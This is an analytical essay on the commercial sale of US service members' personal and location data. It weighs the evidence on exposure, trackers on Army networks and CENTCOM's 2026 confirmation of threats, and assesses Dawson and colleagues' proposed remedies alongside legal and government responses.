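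Fox shows that the labels are for sale, but she does not test whether they pick out the right people. Finding those people is hard because traitors are rare. Suppose that 100 of the roughly 1.3 million Americans on active duty would give secrets to a foreign agent who asked. A profile that correctly flagged 90 of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would still produce about 13,000 false leads, or more than 140 for each real one. Approaching everyone on the list would be reckless, since one loyal soldier could report the agent. The list might still help an intelligence service decide whom to study more closely.

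Her opening example also gives limited support to the danger she describes. Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked hundreds of classified documents to online chat groups. His colleagues had repeatedly raised concerns about his behaviour, and his supervisors had seen him looking at material he did not need for his job. Fox gives no sign that anyone found him through purchased data. She also cites research suggesting that many insiders volunteer rather than wait for a recruiter. Purchased data would do little to create volunteers, although targeted messages might encourage them.

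### How accurate is the data?

The labels may often be wrong. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that neither the Army nor the Department of Defense had confirmed the accuracy of brokers' data. Broker 3 promised the Duke researchers that at least 90% of its data would be accurate. Broker 3 described how it checked email addresses, but the researchers saw no sign that it checked names or personal characteristics.

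The brokers' totals are another reason for caution. Broker 4 claimed to have 587,595 "lead prospects" on active duty, while Broker 6 claimed to have emails for 107,372 active-duty members. The brokers may have been counting different things, and either list could include civilians. At most, the lists cover about 45% and 8% of the active-duty force, so a soldier could be missing from both.

Location records do not depend on guesses about someone's character. In 2024 journalists obtained a free sample from an American broker containing 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. According to a letter from members of Congress that Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) released, the journalists identified 12,313 devices located in or near at least 11 military sites in Germany and tracked American personnel off base. Some of the devices may have belonged to contractors or neighbours. Even so,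 an observer can learn where to look from a phone that regularly travels between a base and one house, whatever label a broker has given its owner.

How much accuracy matters depends on what the buyer wants to do. A propagandist can tolerate many errors because reaching each person costs a fraction of a cent, but a blackmailer who threatens to reveal a gambling habit that his victim does not have will probably fail. Soldiers whose records are correct are still exposed, even if other records are wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Brokers Sell Military Members’ Data for Pennies, Study Finds* reports that Hayley Barton, one of the Duke researchers, called the risk real but difficult to quantify. Neither the purchases nor the catalogue can show how many soldiers an adversary has harmed or recruited through such data.

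### Trackers on the Army's own networks

The ACI's researchers next looked at data leaving the Army's own computers. *Tracking The Trackers* (2025) examined the 1,000 internet addresses that users' computers requested most often on unclassified Army networks in the continental United States in February and March 2024. Dawson is the contact for the report, but Alexander Master, Jaclyn Fox, Nicolas Starck, Maxwell Love and Benjamin Allison wrote it.

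They compared the addresses with a public database of trackers kept by Ghostery, a privacy company. Of the 1,000 addresses, 212 (21.2%) were tracker domains, which exist to receive data about users. Another 104 were ordinary websites that also contained tracking code.

The 21.2% is a share of addresses, not of traffic, so an address that received a hundred million requests counted the same as one that received a few thousand. When Master and colleagues repeated the study for November and December 2024, they could also count requests. Tracker domains made up 19.2% of the top 1,000 addresses but received 41.89% of the requests, or about 957 million out of 2.29 billion. Opening a single page can send requests to many trackers, so this figure doesn't measure the share of browsing time that soldiers spent being tracked.

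One of the addresses belonged to TikTok, although Congress had banned the app from government devices in 2022. Other companies put TikTok's tracking code on their own websites, so a user can send TikTok data without having the app. In the second study the address received 180,009 requests, which ranked it 174th but made up less than 0.01% of the total.

The word "tracker" also covers several activities. In the first study, 57 of the 212 tracker domains were for advertising, which Master and colleagues consider the most worrying kind. Nearly half were for site analytics, such as counting clicks and measuring how long people stay on a page. Another 27 belonged to Akamai, which the database classes as a hosting company. Adobe, whose software the armed services buy, operated more than a third of the tracker domains. Master and colleagues could not tell whether the department had knowingly allowed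 Adobe's tracking or had simply left it on.

Network managers had exempted all 1,000 addresses from a security system that isolates websites and can strip out their trackers. The study therefore shows what was getting past that system, though other defences further along the network may have blocked some of the requests. It doesn't show that a broker sold data from an Army computer or that an adversary bought it. It also doesn't cover government smartphones, which connect through commercial phone companies.

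### What Central Command confirmed

Until 2026, a sceptic could fairly object that researchers had shown how an enemy might use the data, but not that any enemy had done so. Fox and colleagues partly conceded this in 2023, when they wrote that the Army "should not wait for a smoking gun".

The objection became weaker on 28 May 2026, when Reuters published Satter's *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (2026). According to the article, Wyden's staff had asked US Central Command (CENTCOM) whether it knew of adversaries using commercial location data to target Americans in the Middle East. CENTCOM runs American military operations in the region, where the United States had gone to war with Iran in February. It replied that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting the data "to target or surveil US personnel in theater". It had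 tracked the threats and passed them to the staff who protect its troops.

The answer did not name an adversary, give the number of reports or describe an attack. It also left open whether the adversaries had bought or stolen the data. Watching a base to learn its routine would count as surveillance, so the answer does not show that anyone used the data to aim a weapon.

Wyden and 13 other members of Congress, from both parties, put it more strongly, writing that the department had now confirmed that adversaries were exploiting the data to target personnel in war zones, although they quoted CENTCOM's fuller wording in the next paragraph. They called it the department's first confirmation of such targeting in an active war zone. They had asked for more detail but had not received it, and CENTCOM told Stars and Stripes (2026) that it had nothing to add.

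In early March an Iranian drone hit a hotel room in Bahrain and injured two American service members staying there. A CENTCOM spokesperson said there was no reason to believe that smartphone location data had informed the strike, according to NTD's *US Troops at Risk of Being Targeted Using Phone Location Data* (2026).

Another episode from the same war is closer to Dawson's original concern about messages. Service members in the region received threats that appeared to come from Handala Hack, a group with links to Iran. The senders told them that they were under surveillance and that drones and missiles could hit them. Stars and Stripes reported that some of the messages arrived on WhatsApp, which means the senders had soldiers' phone numbers. The Duke researchers had found such numbers on sale for 12 cents with a name and address attached, but the senders could have obtained them in other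 ways, and the newspaper does not identify the source.

The disclosure is still important evidence, because the military command responsible for these troops had received several reports of adversaries exploiting commercial location data and took them seriously enough to circulate them. It supports Dawson's claim about exposure much more than her claim about persuasion.

The data remained available after the disclosure. By September 2026 military officials had turned off advertising trackers on a range of phones and computers, according to The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026). But in a letter that Senator Ron Wyden's office released that month, Wyden and Representative Pat Harrigan cited recent reports that location data from military sites was still on sale. They suggested that parts of the department might have made the change late or incompletely, or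 that brokers might be able to recognise a phone without its advertising number. They were most alarmed by a third possibility, that all of the data was coming from personal phones, which soldiers and contractors carry onto bases and which the department's settings do not control.

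## What remedies does she propose, and what has been done?

Dawson and her co-authors want the Army to reduce the data its people give away and Congress to restrict the trade in the rest. Since 2024 the federal government has limited the sale of Americans' data to hostile countries, and the armed services have turned off advertising trackers on their own devices. Neither step stops American companies from trading soldiers' data with one another.

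### What the Army could do on its own

Most of the proposals for the Army come from *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, which Dawson wrote with Fox, Master and Starck. The four chose measures the Army could take under its existing powers, without waiting for Congress or the Pentagon.

| Proposal | What the Army would do | What would remain exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out service | Buy or build a service that asks brokers to delete data on soldiers, civilian staff and families | Data at brokers that ignore the request or collect the data again |
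| Tracker blocking | Measure, then block, commercial tracking on Army networks and devices | Personal phones, unless the Army extends the blocking to those used for work |
| Contract terms | Limit suppliers' freedom to sell or pass on data, and review what reaches outside doctors through referrals | Data from companies that have no Army contract |
| Red team | Have specialists play the enemy and search public data for what it reveals about the Army | Whatever the team finds but cannot remove |
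| Official channels | Keep unit notices off social media and develop a messaging app for soldiers and families | What soldiers and families post themselves |
| Government sign-in | Encourage more agencies to use government systems such as Login.gov in place of ID.me | Shops that still require ID.me for a discount |
| Home privacy tools | Provide or subsidise password managers, encrypted email and similar services | Purchases and other details that people hand over under their own names |

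They also propose a Data Risk Framework to help commanders judge the danger from data that the Army does not control. A commander's staff would list the kinds of data on sale that could concern the unit, consider who might obtain the data, and work out how it could harm the unit's people or plans. The staff would deal with the most serious risks first. Smith and Starck had called for such a framework in a 2022 commentary reprinted in *Hidden Stratagem*.

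The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has listed sudden silence on social media among the signs that could reveal a deployment, as Sherman told the Senate. Military staff who thought this through might realise that ordering a whole unit offline on the same day would reveal its departure.

The framework uses categories of data, so a staff can apply it without looking up any soldier's records. This protects privacy, but the staff cannot tell whether the data is accurate or whether an enemy has it. A red team could at least check what data is available. That check might reveal which soldiers were ill or in debt, so the Army would need rules to keep those details from the soldiers' commanders.

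The opt-out service has a different weakness, because a buyer needs only one broker that still holds a soldier's record. Fox and colleagues cite an estimate of 5,000 brokers worldwide, so a service that removed a soldier from 95% of them would still leave 250. Brokers also receive new data constantly, so the service would have to keep repeating its requests. It would also need an accurate list of soldiers and their families, which would itself be worth stealing. The service could still make soldiers harder to find for a swindler who buys whatever data is cheapest, but it would do less against an intelligence agency willing to try one broker after another.

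### Why training soldiers is not enough

Fox and colleagues want the Army to train people, and they suggest guides to phone settings, case studies and exercises in which staffs look for weaknesses in their own data. But they warn against relying too much on annual training, because much of the data collection is beyond a soldier's control. Many states let their motor vehicle departments sell drivers' data, and it is hard to buy a new car that does not track its driver. Sherman told the Senate about a case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, alleged that General Motors had collected the precise location of millions of cars every three seconds.

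Dawson told The Markup that she keeps her children off social media but cannot stop companies from collecting data on them through the software their schools use. She said that protecting people at scale would take collective effort and a change in policy.

Soldiers sometimes know the rule but have no practical way to follow it. In *Ukraine conflict heightens US military's data privacy vulnerabilities*, Dawson and Pugh note that soldiers increasingly text about work on commercial apps such as Signal, against Pentagon policy. The Pentagon responded that they should use an approved method, but most of them have no government-issued device. Dawson and Pugh ask for a secure, approved app that works on personal phones.

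The war with Iran has given their view some support. CENTCOM tightened its rules and warned troops that Iran was using footage from their phones to judge whether its attacks had succeeded. Troops still kept using apps that record location, including fitness apps, according to Task & Purpose. Some soldiers may have heeded the warning, but an enemy can get the information it needs from just a few who did not.

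### What she asks of government

Dawson and Pugh want Congress to regulate how companies collect and sell information about service members and their immediate families, either in a general privacy law or a separate one. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced bills to protect service members' data in 2022 and 2025. Fox and colleagues suggest that Army leaders also press for limits on location-based advertising near bases, and for an end to targeting people by military employer.

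A law that protected only soldiers might lead a data broker to keep better records of them than before, because it would have to know who they were to leave them out of its lists. A law that covered everyone would avoid this. In their Brookings paper, Weinberg and Dawson ask for limits on what companies may collect, combine and sell about anyone, not only soldiers.

They also want advertisers to register with a federal body such as the FTC, so that officials and researchers can audit the advertisements. Dawson told CyberWire that a business might apply for an account number, and platforms would sell advertising only to businesses that had one. The process would have to be easy enough for a small family shop. Registration would make it easier to trace who paid for a message, but a foreign service could register a front company. It also would not have affected the fake veterans' ordinary posts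 on Twitter.

Dawson accepts that registration would "absolutely cut" the platforms' advertising income, which pays for free services. She replies that the profits come at the expense of civic life, and that the country already restricts advertising for cigarettes and alcohol. When The Markup asked whether the law should ban behavioural advertising altogether, she answered "Yes, of course," and added that this was her own position, not the Defense Department's. Such a ban would still allow a carmaker to advertise beside an article about cars, since that requires no knowledge of the reader. It is unclear how much less these advertisements would earn, and some free services might not survive the loss.

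Her proposal to open the platforms' algorithms to outside researchers deserves more support than the others, even from people who doubt her account of the danger. She told CyberWire that company staff had sometimes let slip that they did not know what their own algorithms were doing. With access to the platforms' records, researchers could test whether people move from one group to another along the paths she and Weinberg describe. Weinberg and Dawson would go further and treat every change to an algorithm as an experiment on human subjects, with the same oversight as other such research. Platforms change their systems constantly, so a full review of each change would be slow. Reviewing only the changes most likely to cause harm would be more practical.

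Weinberg and Dawson's most contentious proposal is that platforms stop recommending, and stop paying, anyone who "weaponizes narratives which undermine civil society and national security." They argue that this would not limit free speech because people could still post, and the companies would only stop finding them an audience. The distinction is real, but small on a platform where most readers find posts through recommendations.

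They also leave open who decides which content is acceptable. The German Marshall Fund's *Safeguarding Democracy Against Disinformation*, a think tank's plan for regulating digital media, warns against vague rules that let governments define "good" or "bad" content. The WARP framework would not settle this, since almost any political message fits it. A real veteran who complained about homelessness among veterans could lose his audience along with the Russian who impersonated him. A narrower rule against accounts that lie about who runs them would catch the Russian without anyone having to judge what he posted.

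### Is she right about the law?

Dawson is right that American law leaves large gaps, but her explanation of them in the introduction to *Hidden Stratagem* contains two mistakes. She writes that Section 230 places technology companies "outside of regulatory restrictions." Its central provision, which Stanger (2024) quotes in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, is much narrower. Under it, no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. That does not cover a company's own conduct, such as collecting a soldier's location.

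The FTC can act against companies, including platforms, for unfair or deceptive practices. In 2019, the year before Dawson's preprint, it imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook over privacy violations. But it usually proceeds one company at a time, and a company that follows a vague privacy policy is harder to accuse of deception than one that breaks a clear promise.

Weakening Section 230 would not end the trade in data. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that it would also entrench the largest platforms, because small and new companies could not bear the legal risk of more liability.

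Dawson also wrongly names Sarbanes-Oxley as the law that regulates banks' data. Congress passed that law in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to make companies' financial reports more reliable. It includes record-keeping rules, but the main federal law on how banks handle customers' personal information is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which *Death by a Thousand Cuts* lists correctly. Fox and colleagues also found that some banks popular with military families had website trackers from Neustar, now part of the credit agency TransUnion. The contrast Dawson draws between regulated banks and unregulated platforms is therefore weaker than it looks.

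Her broader point does not depend on either mistake. Federal privacy law covers particular sectors, such as health care, banking and education, and companies outside them can often buy and sell the same information. For example, a hospital must protect a soldier's diagnosis, but a data broker may be free to infer the illness from the soldier's purchases and sell that inference.

Some states give residents more protection. Mitchell (2025), in *Data as a Weapon*, counted 15 with consumer privacy laws. These laws often leave individuals to opt out, a process Mitchell finds slow and confusing. Mitchell would require companies to ask permission first. Fox and colleagues make a similar complaint and point out that state laws left gaps in protection for soldiers at large bases in North Carolina and Washington state.

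The United States had no general federal privacy statute when Dawson wrote. The American Privacy Rights Act, introduced in 2024, stalled, and in October 2025 Sherman was still urging Congress to pass a comprehensive law. In 2026 the members of Congress who wrote to the Pentagon about location data asked it to enrol personnel living in California in that state's system for deleting brokers' records, according to the letter from Senator Ron Wyden's office. A federal right to deletion for every soldier would have reduced the need to rely on one state's system.

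### The government is also a customer

American agencies buy the kind of data that Dawson wants to restrict. Yelin told CyberWire's listeners that the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the tax authorities had used commercial location data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to obtain location records from a phone company. A Treasury inspector general concluded that the same reasoning might apply to purchased data. Wyden proposed a bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, to require a warrant.

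That bill would protect Americans from their own government but would not stop foreign governments from buying the data. Dawson, by contrast, complained to CyberWire that the Defense Department was one of the few agencies not allowed to look at this data, while adversaries could use it "all day long." Smith and Starck, however, write that the department buys data from brokers. These accounts could both be partly right if intelligence staff are allowed to buy data that those who protect soldiers are not allowed to examine.

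Limits on collection would address both concerns, because neither government could buy data that no one had gathered. But American agencies would also lose a useful source. Sherman told the Senate that commercial and open-source data had given the United States opportunities in military and intelligence work, which gives some officials a reason to prefer a narrower law.

### What the government has done since 2024

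In 2024 Congress passed a law of the narrower kind, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which bars brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. In January 2025 the Justice Department published a rule restricting transfers of bulk personal data and government-related data to "countries of concern" and buyers tied to them. The rule also requires American sellers to make other foreign buyers promise not to resell the data to those countries.

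The Duke researchers bought data using an apparent address in Singapore, which neither measure treats as hostile, and a buyer might get round both measures in the same way. A front company there could sign the promise and break it. Sherman warned the Senate that Chinese organisations might use front companies like this. The measures' effect depends largely on whether officials look for such sales. An FTC action in February 2026 put brokers that infer military status on notice, according to *Protecting Servicemembers' Data*, an article from Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services.

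At the Senate hearing in October 2025, Sherman asked Congress to make the Pentagon look for gaps in its defences and to tighten privacy rules for its contractors. He said a 2018 policy banning location features on devices in operational areas had been "wholly inadequate" against other ways of collecting location data. He also summarised the proposals Dawson and her colleagues made in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, but did not credit them with any law or rule.

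GAO had been studying the same problem at Congress's request, and its 2025 report supports the case for a Data Risk Framework. GAO found that eight of the ten parts of the Defense Department it examined had not assessed threats in all the required areas, which include force protection and insider threats. Most had looked only at operations security, the protection of information about military plans and activities. Biometric Update reported that the Pentagon's central offices had issued some guidance, but that it did not meaningfully address commercial data collection or the use of personal devices.

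In the 2026 letter, members of Congress asked the Pentagon what it had done about each of the six recommendations in *Tracking The Trackers*, which Dawson's colleagues at the ACI wrote. They also asked whether the Pentagon's contracts stop suppliers from selling data about its personnel. They wanted answers by 26 June.

In July 2026 the Army ordered units to consolidate thousands of local social media pages into a smaller network of authorised accounts, partly to reduce operational risk, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army optimizes digital footprint to enhance communication* (2026). This overlaps with one of Dawson's proposals, and having fewer official pages should make impostors easier to spot. But Fox and colleagues wanted units to stop posting notices on social media altogether, so that no family would need an account with a company that collects its data.

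The change closest to what they asked for is that the services turned off the advertising number on their own devices. This number lets brokers connect a phone's records from different apps and, as Gizmodo explains, build a searchable map of where the phone has been. Turning it off makes those connections harder. The Air Force adopted its policy only in July 2026, after Congress asked about it, according to the later letter from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Data from the months before the change could still help an adversary learn a base's routines, though it would not show where anyone is now.
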